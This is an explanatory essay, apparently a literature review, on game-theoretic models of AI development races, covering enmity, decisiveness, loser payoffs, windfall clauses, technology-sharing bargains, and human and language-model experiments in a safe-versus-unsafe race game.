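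The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, whatever the labs know about each other. One reason is that a lab's precautions now also make its rival's victory safer, which a hostile lab doesn't value. In the simplified game with equal labs, the safety level falls from 2/m to 2γ/m, where m is decisiveness and γ is the winner's share of the weight. With equal weights and m = 4, the level falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

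The other reason is that losers are usually the weaker labs, which cut more corners. This matters most in the races that looked safest before. A leader with a large lead can take every precaution, but the race is still dangerous if half the danger comes from a weaker lab with a safety level of 0.1. At lower enmity, the weakest labs can become more careful, because a lab that values its rival's success now has a reason not to endanger it. When both enmity and γ are low enough, the weakest labs take full precautions.

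Emery and colleagues link γ to the way AI develops. If one lab suddenly discovers an algorithm that gives it transformative AI, and the others can copy a safe version, the winner's conduct is nearly all that matters. If capabilities rise gradually, the laggards also have powerful systems by the end, and their conduct matters almost as much. Gradual progress may therefore make a race safer by making small leads less valuable, but also more dangerous by giving careless laggards powerful systems. Which effect is larger depends on the model's parameters.

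### Who should know what

Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, but it doesn't have to be extremely high. In Emery and colleagues' simulations with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, the more dangerous case switches from private to public information at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives only a 65 percent chance of winning. The switch would come at a different point with other values of enmity and μ.

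When a small lead is less decisive, laggards win more often, which adds danger because they are reckless. But labs also gain less by cutting corners, which reduces danger. If capabilities are public, two evenly matched labs respond to the smaller gain by quickly raising their safety levels. If capabilities are private, a weak lab doesn't know whether its rival is just as weak, so it keeps taking risks.

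The journal version illustrates this with weapons programmes. In October 1957, Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the rush. By contrast, the sizes of most nuclear arsenals are public, and countries that could build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, can see that racing would be futile.

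Publicity can also start a race between close rivals. Eisenhower had underestimated the Soviet programme, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, he gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, built its nuclear bombs in secret, and its rivals didn't respond by building their own.

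These cases illustrate the mechanism but provide little evidence for it, because there is only one example for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information. Argentina and Brazil also faced the threat of international retaliation, which is unrelated to being behind.

### What makes an AI race decisive?

According to Emery and colleagues, how much a small lead matters depends on how well researchers know what will work. If they are confident that known methods and more computing power will produce transformative AI, the lab with the most computing power is likely to get there first, and a small lead matters a lot. If they don't know which algorithms will work, a small lab may succeed before a big one. Emery and colleagues conclude that, considering only how hard labs race, unpredictable jumps in AI progress may be safer than steady scaling, because a lab gains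 less by taking risks when it can't predict the results. Bostrom, by contrast, worries about random, discontinuous jumps.

The model assumes that everyone knows which precautions work. But if progress in AI is hard to predict, the results of safety research may be too, according to a footnote in the paper.

The atomic bomb is their example of a race that became more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the US and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work and could forecast how long building one would take. Spending then rose sharply, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP. The United States went ahead with the first test despite Teller's fears that it could ignite the atmosphere.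 The timing fits the model, but by 1942 the United States was also at war with Germany, so the example can't separate the effect of greater decisiveness from that of greater enmity.

In the model, labs act on how decisive they believe the race to be, so a lab that wrongly thinks a small lead will settle everything cuts just as many corners as one that is right. Emery-Xu and his co-authors therefore warn in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can make the race more dangerous. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and his co-authors admit that it is hard to quantify, and Gan chooses a value that makes the labs in his takeoff scenario race at an assumed speed.

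Two commenters on the forum post disagree about how this applies to AI. One, who had summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, argues that payoff cliffs mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody is sure who will win and a company that comes second can still capture a lot of value. This commenter concludes that sharing information about capabilities is probably harmless. The other thinks that most of the bad incentives come from smooth payoffs, and imagines a game of hundreds of rounds in which labs receive resources and power in each round in proportion to their investment in capabilities. A lab can't build a team of a hundred researchers without showing something profitable, so it has a reason to put capabilities first long before anybody wins the race. The post's author agreed that this was an important case and replied that, if it is right, "(known) fast takeoffs might be safer".

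## What changes when the loser keeps something?

In the simplified race game, the loser gets nothing, but most runners-up get something. A company that comes second in AI can still sell a good product, and a country that comes second can still buy medicines that the winner's AI helped to discover. The game can include this by giving the loser a payoff L, between 0 and 1, if no disaster occurs. The winner still gets 1, and a disaster still leaves both labs with nothing.

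Only one step of the earlier calculation for two equal labs changes. If both have a safety level of s, a win is now worth only s × (1 − L) more than a loss, instead of s, so each lab gains less by cutting corners. With decisiveness m, the labs stop cutting when

s = 2 / (m × (1 − L)),

and both labs take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. At a decisiveness of 10, the results are:

| What the loser keeps (L) | Safety level | Chance of disaster | Each lab's expected payoff |
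|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 0.9 |

L equals 1 minus enmity, so this is the formula for equal labs from the last section, rewritten in terms of L. Enmity sounds like a feeling, but a loser's payoff can also come from sales, a licence or a treaty, which other people can change.

The amount of corner-cutting depends on decisiveness multiplied by the gap between winning and losing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* shows that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. However, a small gap can make up for high decisiveness. Labs with a decisiveness of 10 and a loser's payoff (L) of 0.8 are as careful as labs with a decisiveness of 2 and an L of 0. At a decisiveness of 100, though, equal labs cut their safety level to 0.1 even when L is 0.8.

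### A chance of the prize or a share of it

A regulator may not calm a race by dividing the prize. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.1 and decisiveness is 10, which gives it a 73 percent chance of winning everything. If the regulator instead gives it 73 percent of the prize for certain and the other lab 27 percent, each lab's expected share stays the same.

The losing lab now gets something, but a lab that cares only about its average payoff has as strong an incentive to cut corners as before, provided its share depends on caution in the same way its chance of winning did. If a little less caution would have raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, it now raises its share by one percentage point, which is worth the same.

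A more useful reform would guarantee each lab part of the prize. The formula gives the same result whether the winner gets 1 and the loser gets L, or both labs get L for certain and compete for the remaining 1 − L. Only the contested part gives them a reason to cut corners.

For labs that dislike risk, a chance of winning the whole prize is no longer equivalent to the same share of it. Suppose a lab's satisfaction is the square root of its share, so half the prize is worth 0.71 to it and the whole prize is worth 1. If it has an even chance of winning everything, it stands to lose 0.5 in a disaster, and an extra percentage point of chance adds 0.01, or 2 percent of what is at stake. If it is certain to get half, it stands to lose 0.71, and an extra percentage point of share adds 0.007, or 1 percent of what is at stake. Sharing makes this lab more careful because it gains less from pulling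 ahead, relative to what it could lose in a disaster.

The argument that sharing the prize makes the race safer also breaks down when the danger depends on who wins. In the race game, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a lab that cuts corners puts only its own victory at risk. If the labs share the market, both AIs are in use, and we can suppose that the chance of disaster is the average for the two. If one of two equal labs then cuts its safety level by 0.01, overall safety falls by 0.005. The lab owns only half of the market, so it loses 0.0025, compared with 0.005 for the same cut in the winner-take-all version. At a decisiveness of 10 and an L of 0, the labs that share stop cutting at a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.2. Dividing the prize makes the race more dangerous here because half of the loss from each lab's carelessness falls on its rival.

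### How hard people compete for a shared prize

Laboratory experiments can test whether people treat a chance of winning a prize and a share of that prize alike. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) compared three ways of awarding the same prize. The researchers gave each of 144 Purdue University students 100 francs, an experimental currency, in every round. The computer matched each student with a random, anonymous opponent, and both then chose an effort between 0 and 100. Each extra unit of effort cost more than the last. An effort of 50 cost 25 francs, and an effort of 100 cost all 100.

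The computer multiplied each student's effort by a random number to get their performance. This number was between 0.5 and 1.5 in half of the sessions and between 0 and 2 in the others, which left more to luck. The students competed for a prize of 100 francs in 20 rounds under each of three rules: the better performer took the prize, the computer drew a winner with chances proportional to performance, or the two students split the prize in proportion to performance.

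For players who care only about average earnings, theory predicts the same effort in the lottery as in the sharing contest. The first figure in each pair below is for the sessions with less luck:

| Rule | Predicted effort | Average effort | Average earnings (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer takes all | 70.7 / 50.0 | 62.4 / 51.2 | 6.7 / 20.8 |
| Lottery | 34.6 / 31.1 | 51.3 / 46.1 | 19.7 / 25.8 |
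| Sharing | 34.6 / 31.1 | 45.2 / 42.4 | 27.1 / 28.9 |

The students competed hardest when the better performer was sure to win, as the theory predicts. They also competed harder in the lottery than in the sharing contest, which the theory doesn't predict. Sharing lowered effort by 6 points in the sessions with less luck and by 4 in the others. Even so, students who shared the prize put in about a third more effort than predicted.

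People seem to try harder in the lottery partly because they like to win. Cason and colleagues also ran a contest with a prize of zero, and almost 60 percent of the students spent money on it. Those who spent more on this worthless prize also tried harder in the other contests, and the link was about twice as strong in the lottery as in the sharing contest. Risk aversion can't explain the difference. Risk-averse students held back more in the lottery, where effort earns only a chance of the prize, so risk aversion alone should have made effort lower there than in the sharing contest.

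*Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests*, a dissertation, describes another experiment, which compared contests with several prizes. People put in less effort when the prizes were equal than when they were unequal. This fits the formula, in which effort depends on the difference between winning and losing.

The students in these experiments could not cause a disaster, so the experiments measure only how hard people compete, and effort in most contests is harmless or even useful. They do suggest one risk for AI, which is that sharing the prize attracts competitors. In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) let people choose whether to enter. Proportional prizes drew more entrants and produced more total achievement than a single prize, because weaker contestants were less discouraged. If a regulator promises every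 AI lab a share, weak labs may join a race they would otherwise have stayed out of. The models disagree about whether additional labs make the race more dangerous.

### Enmity between states

A state that loses a technology race may fear domination, in which case L is close to 0. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study such rivalries in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from 2022. Two states want to be first to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and may move up a level by chance in each period. It can wait to move up, or deploy any version of the technology up to its current level. The most powerful version a state can build works more often than weaker ones, but the state understands it less well, so it is more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

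The winner gets 0, the loser gets minus its enmity, and a disaster gives both states −1. Suppose two states at level 2 are both waiting for level 3. Each has an even chance of getting there first, so each expects to lose half of e, its enmity. One of them now considers deploying a level-1 version, which it understands fairly well. The attempt would end the race with probability q, and it has a probability r of ending it in disaster. If the race ends, the state no longer faces the expected loss of e/2, so the attempt gains it q × e/2 and costs it r. It should deploy if

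e × q > 2r.

If q is 12.5 percent and r is 1 percent, both states wait as long as enmity is at most 0.16. As in the two-lab formula, how much a state minds losing is multiplied by how much it can reduce its chance of losing by taking a risk.

The product e × q also determines whether a close race is safer than an uneven one. When e × q is no more than 2r, neither state deploys anything early, and there is no risk. In a middle range, a laggard at level 1 waits because it barely understands the only version it can build. If it catches up, both states deploy the level-1 version, so the danger rises. When enmity is high and the level-1 version works well enough, the laggard deploys it at once. The danger then falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. Stafford and his co-authors prove this pattern under certain conditions on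 the risks and the speed of progress, and they find a similar pattern in simulations for many other values.

They illustrate enmity with three countries. If the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to catch up, but Russia might. In response, the leader may deploy earlier than it would like, to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster.

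In the two-lab game, a big lead makes the race fairly safe, because the laggard's recklessness matters only if it wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard can cause a disaster without winning. A laggard is then safest when it is so far behind that even a gamble would not help it, and it becomes more dangerous as it improves.

Lower enmity never raises the risk in this model, at least in the safest equilibrium, the one the authors study. But it can make safety research backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version before reaching level 3 if that version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it is used. If researchers reduce that chance to 16 percent, both states use their most powerful versions at every stage, and the total risk rises. Highly hostile states would have used the dangerous version anyway, so making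 it safer is more likely to reduce their total risk.

### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues model two states that either pause or race to superintelligence, and they use W for the size of the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. W is therefore the same as 1 − L. It is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if both states gain equally. The thresholds for pausing in the last section assumed that W was 1.

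For two equal states, their formulas come down to a simple comparison. If the rival is pausing, a state should pause too when

1 + C ≥ k × W,

where k depends on decisiveness and on the risk that racing adds. The left side is the distance between a safe win and a catastrophe. W is the distance between a safe win and a safe loss. At a decisiveness of 10, with their 15 percent risk of catastrophe for a winner that raced, k is about 2.6. If the rival is racing, pausing means probably losing, and k is about 9.9.

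| Winner's advantage (W) | Lowest C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | Lowest C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.0 |

When C is below the first threshold, both states race. When it is above the second, both pause whatever they expect of each other. In between, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. For example, the states race if W and C are both 1. If W falls to 0.5, they can sustain a pause, although neither fears a catastrophe more than before. When W is 0.3, a pause can hold even if a state considers a catastrophe no worse than the complete defeat it would suffer at W = 1.

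Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because C is rising. They cite opinion polls, warnings from researchers, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. This is evidence that people worry more, but it doesn't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival, and it isn't evidence about W. A government that comes to believe in superintelligence may become more afraid of both the technology and what a rival could do with it. Since the condition compares 1 + C with W, increases in C and W partly cancel out.

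The paper also models an unusually good pause, one that removes all risk of catastrophe, and it assumes that the race ends permanently when one state succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might later build its own superintelligence. In that case, the winner's precautions would no longer be enough to keep the loser's share safe.

### Promising the winnings away

Developers could raise the loser's payoff by agreeing, before anyone has won, that the winner will give part of its winnings away. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed such an agreement in 2020, the windfall clause, in which AI firms commit to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' game, mostly in the version where labs can see each other's capability.

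The clause works because a donation benefits the loser as much as the winner. How much they benefit depends on what they think of the cause. Bova and colleagues measure this with "donation enmity", which is 0 if a firm values a donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if it considers it as bad as a disaster.

In the earlier race, the leader is ahead by 0.3, enmity is 0.5, and the leader's safety level is 0.6 without a clause. If both firms have pledged half the prize and donation enmity is 0.4, the winner values the half it keeps at 0.5 and the donation at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, for a total of 0.8. The loser values the half its rival keeps at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the donation at 0.3, for a total of 0.55. The loser therefore gets 69 percent of what the winner gets, up from 50 percent without a clause.

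The pledge in effect lowers enmity from 0.5 to 0.31, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.96 without losing its place. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.77 even though it has promised half the prize to charity, because the prize is now much less likely to be destroyed. The laggard's rises from 0.3 to 0.53. The pledge also helps without the rule that the slightest lead wins. In the smooth game with two equal labs and a decisiveness of 10, it raises the safety level from 0.4 to 0.64 and each lab's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.43.

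If the firms pledge everything, neither cares who wins, so neither cuts corners. Bova and colleagues find that, in a moderately dangerous race between two firms, both would gain from such a pledge as long as donation enmity is no more than about 0.4. In more dangerous races, firms would accept causes they like less, perhaps even less than they like their rival, because the alternative is a probable disaster.

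A firm that is far enough ahead to take full precautions anyway would refuse to sign the clause, because it would give up part of its prize and gain nothing. But Bova and colleagues find that firms can usually agree on a clause more easily once they know each other's capabilities, partly because they can then pledge only as much as full safety requires. They still advise against waiting for that knowledge, since it may take time to set up the clause and persuade every competitor, and safety research may need to grow soon. They suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined. This condition protects firms from being the only one to pledge, but it also lets a single holdout block the agreement.

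Enforcement is the larger problem. A firm would owe the most under the clause just after building the most powerful technology in the world, and Bova and colleagues note that the firm may then be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If the other firms expect this, the pledge doesn't change L, and they race as before. The clause also works only for prizes that a winner can give away. It could calm firms that want profits, but a state that fears a rival's weapons would not feel much safer if that rival gave away half its AI income.

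### Sharing knowledge with states that stop

A leading state could instead offer its rival something in exchange for leaving the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, bases its proposal on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear power in return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides much of that help.

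In their model, two states can pay for AI research in each period. Every discovery brings income, and its first use sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. One discovery will produce transformative AI, but nobody knows which. From then on, the state that made that discovery receives a benefit in every period and the other suffers a loss.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops doing research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology for free, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. If either side cheats, both go back to racing permanently.

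Paying the laggard in cash to stop doing research may not work. The laggard falls further behind while it collects the money, until it can no longer threaten to race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would go back to racing before that point. The leader can foresee that too, so the two never make the deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the laggard stays close enough to threaten to race.

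*The IAEA Solution* shows that, when the rewards for being first are high, rivals may be able to use this bargain to avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking, and a leader three or more ahead would rather keep its discoveries and risk being overtaken.

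The example also shows that the two ways of helping the loser can conflict. In it, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. If the loser loses only 1, the leader won't share at any gap, because a race is no longer bad enough to be worth avoiding. A treaty that made defeat milder could therefore remove the leader's reason to offer the bargain. Milder defeat would also reduce the incentive to cut corners, but we can't use the model to compare the two effects, because its states choose only whether to do research, not how carefully to do it.

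The deal can work even when monitoring is poor. Stafford and Trager find that, for some parameter values, a laggard that is receiving technology has no reason to do secret research, because research is expensive and transformative AI is probably a long way off. They also find that a fixed schedule of transfers can sometimes replace inspection when the leader might hide its discoveries.

The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports Stafford and Trager. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Countries without the bomb, some of which were thought to be within ten years of building one, refused to accept this without something in return. The final version guaranteed them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. But alliances and security guarantees also kept countries from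 building them, and some researchers have found that states that received civilian help were more likely to pursue weapons later. Stafford and Trager also mention the historian Swango, who doubts that the treaty was a trade, since the United States shared nuclear technology with some countries that had not signed it.

The treaty could also rely on a boundary between a reactor and a bomb, which inspectors can check. In the AI model, the discoveries that the leader gives away are steps toward transformative AI, so each one brings the laggard closer to it. If the agreement collapses late, the race resumes with both states close to transformative AI.

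## How does the length of the race change behaviour, in theory and in experiments?

In most of the games so far, labs earn nothing until somebody wins. Real developers sell products along the way, and the longer the race, the more this income matters to them. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with both market income in every round and a single prize at the finish line.

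### A prize and an income

Two companies each need to complete W steps of development. In each round, a company either works safely, paying a cost c to advance one step, or works unsafely, advancing s > 1 steps at no cost. The companies split a market benefit, b, each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also wins a prize, B, which the two split if they tie. Unsafe work can lead to a setback that wipes out everything the company has earned, with probability p for a company that never works safely.

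In Han and colleagues' main example, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. Two safe companies each receive 2 per round and pay 1 for safety, which leaves 1. If only one is unsafe, it takes 60 percent of the market, or 2.4, and its safe rival receives 1.6 and pays 1 for safety, which leaves 0.6. Two unsafe companies get 2 each.

In the model, some companies always work safely, some always work unsafely, and others, called reciprocators, work safely in the first round and then copy their rival's previous choice.

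Suppose the prize is 10,000 and the chance of a setback is 60 percent. Han and colleagues' formulas give these average payoffs per round for a race of 100 rounds and a race of a million:

| Company | Rival | 100 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 61.0 | 0.97 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30.8 | 0.80 |
| Reciprocator | Unsafe | 2.0 | 2.0 |
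| Unsafe | Reciprocator | 60.8 | 0.81 |

In the short race, the prize is worth 100 per round, so the market income hardly matters. A company earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both were safe. Reciprocators can't stop this, because by the time a reciprocator responds, it is already behind and its rival takes the prize.

In the long race, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so companies depend on their income from each round. An unsafe company facing a safe one gains 1.4 per round in income, but a 60 percent chance of losing everything cancels this out. Always-safe companies still do badly against unsafe ones, because they pay for safety while their rival takes most of the market. Reciprocators avoid that loss by giving up safety too, and when two reciprocators meet, they do as well as safe companies. In this example, with the prize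 fixed at 10,000, reciprocators gain the advantage over unsafe companies once the race is longer than about 2,900 rounds.

In this model, the length of the race matters only through B/W, the value of the prize per round. A race of a million rounds for a prize of 100 million gives nearly the same payoffs as a race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. A gradual takeoff would therefore make racers more careful only if the final prize did not outweigh decades of income. People who expect AI to bring lasting dominance might reasonably think the prize would outweigh that income.

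### How much risk it takes to make racers careful

When the finish is near and the prize dominates, two safe companies each earn B/2 over W rounds. Two unsafe companies also earn B/2 each, but they finish in W/s rounds and keep the money only with probability 1 − p. Safety gives both a higher average if 1 > s(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

With s at 1.5, the threshold is 0.33. To predict what companies will actually do, Han and colleagues compare the two types in a population that is half safe and half unsafe. A safe company then earns B/(2W) when it meets another safe one and almost nothing otherwise. An unsafe company expects (1 − p) × sB/W against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Safe companies come out ahead only if

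p > 1 − 1/(3s),

which is 0.78. Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe companies take over even though everyone would earn more by being safe.

If the race is very long, b and c replace s in the condition for safety to be better for both companies. With the numbers above, the thresholds are:

| The chance of a setback must exceed | Near finish | Distant finish |
|---|---|---|
| For both companies to earn more by being safe | 0.33 | 0.50 |
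| For always-safe companies to displace unsafe ones | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| For reciprocators to displace unsafe ones | 0.78 | 0.25 |

The last row shows the biggest effect of length, partly because of the formulas' generous assumption that a reciprocator that has turned unsafe collects the unsafe income with no risk of a setback. Han and colleagues also solve a version in which a setback destroys the rival's earnings as well, and there the reciprocators' threshold in a long race rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The thresholds for a near finish stay the same, because a company about to lose the prize has little else at stake.

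Adding competitors makes a short race worse. The level of risk at which safe companies prevail rises from 0.78 with two companies to 0.94 with five, because it becomes more likely that an unsafe company wins.

Inspection can also change behaviour in a long race. In Han and colleagues' model, unsafe companies can be caught and lose that round's income. If they are caught half the time, the reciprocators' threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.17. In a short race, a round's income is trivial next to the prize, so Han and colleagues suggest that regulators control the speed of development instead.

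Their most surprising advice is that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race. At a risk of 0.4, for example, reciprocators keep everyone safe, but the companies would earn more on average if all of them were unsafe. This comparison counts only the companies' own payoffs. If a setback also harmed customers or the public, the extra income might not justify the harm, so the advice fits a failed product launch much better than a loss of control.

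The model also rewards speed because it averages winnings over rounds. Two unsafe companies in a short race win the same prize as two safe ones, but sooner. If companies cared about their total winnings rather than their winnings per round, any risk of a setback would make safety better for both. The threshold of 0.33 therefore depends on the assumption that finishing early is valuable in itself, perhaps because the benefits of the technology start sooner.

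### Copying and planning

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players imitate success rather than work out their best move. In their main example, 100 companies play the race against each other. From time to time, one company compares its average payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The chance of switching follows the same S-shaped formula as the logistic contest success function. With their usual setting, a company that compares itself with one earning 10 more copies it 73 percent of the time. Companies also occasionally try a strategy at random. The researchers then calculate how much of the time each strategy dominates in the long run.

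Companies that imitate each other can all end up unsafe, an outcome that companies that plan would avoid. In the short race with a 70 percent setback risk, a company with a safe rival earns 51 per round by being safe and about 46 by being unsafe, so two companies that trusted each other would both stay safe. But in an evenly mixed population, unsafe companies average 34 per round and safe ones 26, so others copy the unsafe companies until nobody is safe.

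Planning can also make things worse, because a deliberate player may find a strategy that the model leaves out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* raises this objection to earlier race models, including this one. Domingos and Han add a strategy that is unsafe in the first round and copies the rival afterwards. Against a company that is always safe, it makes one unsafe move, stays half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at almost no risk. With this strategy available, always being safe is never an equilibrium in their game.

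A handful of AI labs, each with a strategy team, may not resemble a population of a hundred imitators. But labs do copy each other's release schedules and methods, and nobody has enough experience of this race to calculate the best move. A model based on imitation is more plausible as a description of how habits spread through an industry than as a prediction of what two leading labs will do near the end of the race.

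Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, drop the assumption that every company competes with every other. In their simulations, companies race against and copy only their neighbours in a network. Placing them on a grid with four neighbours each changes almost nothing. But in scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many links and most companies have few, unsafe work becomes much rarer in short races. The hubs tend to be safe, and other companies imitate them because they earn a lot from competing in many races at once. Dividing each company's payoff by its number of rivals removes nearly all of this reduction in unsafe work.

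They also make some companies permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a short race, a small number of these companies can lead many others to act safely. In a long race, making only the best-connected company safe is usually enough to make a whole network of 1,000 companies safe, even at low levels of risk where the companies would earn more by being unsafe. This suggests that regulators could concentrate on a few influential firms, although a frontier race among five or six labs has no large network through which safe behaviour could spread.

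### What people do in a short race

Domingos and Han tested a short version of the race on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the decisions of 338. Pairs of participants played the game outlined earlier, in which whoever has made more progress after an unknown number of rounds wins a prize. After each round, both saw what the other had done. They earned the same incomes as in the example above, in an experimental currency:

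| Own move | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A safe move advanced a participant by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The prize was 100 units, worth £2, and tied participants got 50 each. Only winners risked losing everything. Their risk was the share of their moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

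The prize of 100, spread over about nine rounds, was worth 11 per round, far more than the income. The experiment therefore resembles Han and colleagues' race with a near finish, except that unsafe moves did not make the race end sooner. Two participants who always played unsafe could expect 68 units each before accounting for setbacks, compared with 59 for two who always played safe, so playing safe was better for both once the maximum risk exceeded about 13 percent.

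Players who only want to maximise their average earnings should behave very differently at a maximum risk of 60 percent than at 90 percent. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a participant who does the same expects 27 units at 60 percent but only 7 at 90 percent. One who plays safe once and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind, never faces the setback and expects about 17 units, so at 90 percent it is better to lose the race on purpose. Likewise, in Domingos and Han's evolutionary model with strong imitation of success, 98 percent of moves are unsafe when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent.

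People did not behave as the model predicted. After the first round, they played unsafe 56 percent of the time in both original groups. Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people more careful and that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they played unsafe, but the data supported neither prediction. After seeing how the first participants behaved, Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group, where unsafe play was 64 percent. They can bring their model closer to these results by making imitation much noisier. But at the best-fitting setting, a player who earns 10 less than another copies that player only 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

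The rival's previous move influenced participants more than the risk did. The odds that a participant played unsafe more than doubled if the rival had played unsafe in the previous round. Participants who started with an unsafe move were also somewhat more likely to play unsafe later, though this link was weaker.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both participants had played safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this estimate is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for the first move. For participants who had just played unsafe, the estimates instead suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to do so again. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they caution that the links may not be causal.

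Participants responded to their rivals as reciprocators would, and the same response appears in many older experiments with repeated games. This suggests that one careless company could lead others to be careless too. But reciprocators keep a race safe only if they start with a safe move and meet others who do the same, and here many participants opened with an unsafe one.

### What language models do

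*Humans Are More Diverse* put language models into the same game. The researchers compared 340 of the human participants with seven models, ranging from small, cheap ones such as GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 5. Each model played 60 times, against copies of itself. These are the shares of unsafe moves in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
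| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano matched people's average, but no model reproduced the variety of their play. When the researchers sorted all the games by their sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two, each beginning with safe moves by both players. Three mostly safe patterns accounted for 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games.

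Some models also responded to risk much more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never did when it was 90 percent. GPT-5-nano played unsafe between 12 and 15 percent of the time at every risk level. The best predictor of a person's next move was the rival's previous move. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5, but GPT-5-nano's moves depended much more on whether it was ahead or behind.

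A sentence in the prompt could affect behaviour more than all of this. Changing the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. In people, risk attitudes measured before the game had almost no relation to how they played.

It isn't clear that the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Its moves could also change when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters. The larger models may do better, but the paper has no equivalent test for them.

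It's also unclear from the races with three to five players whether more competitors make play less safe. GPT-5-nano's unsafe share was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

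### The treatment that is missing

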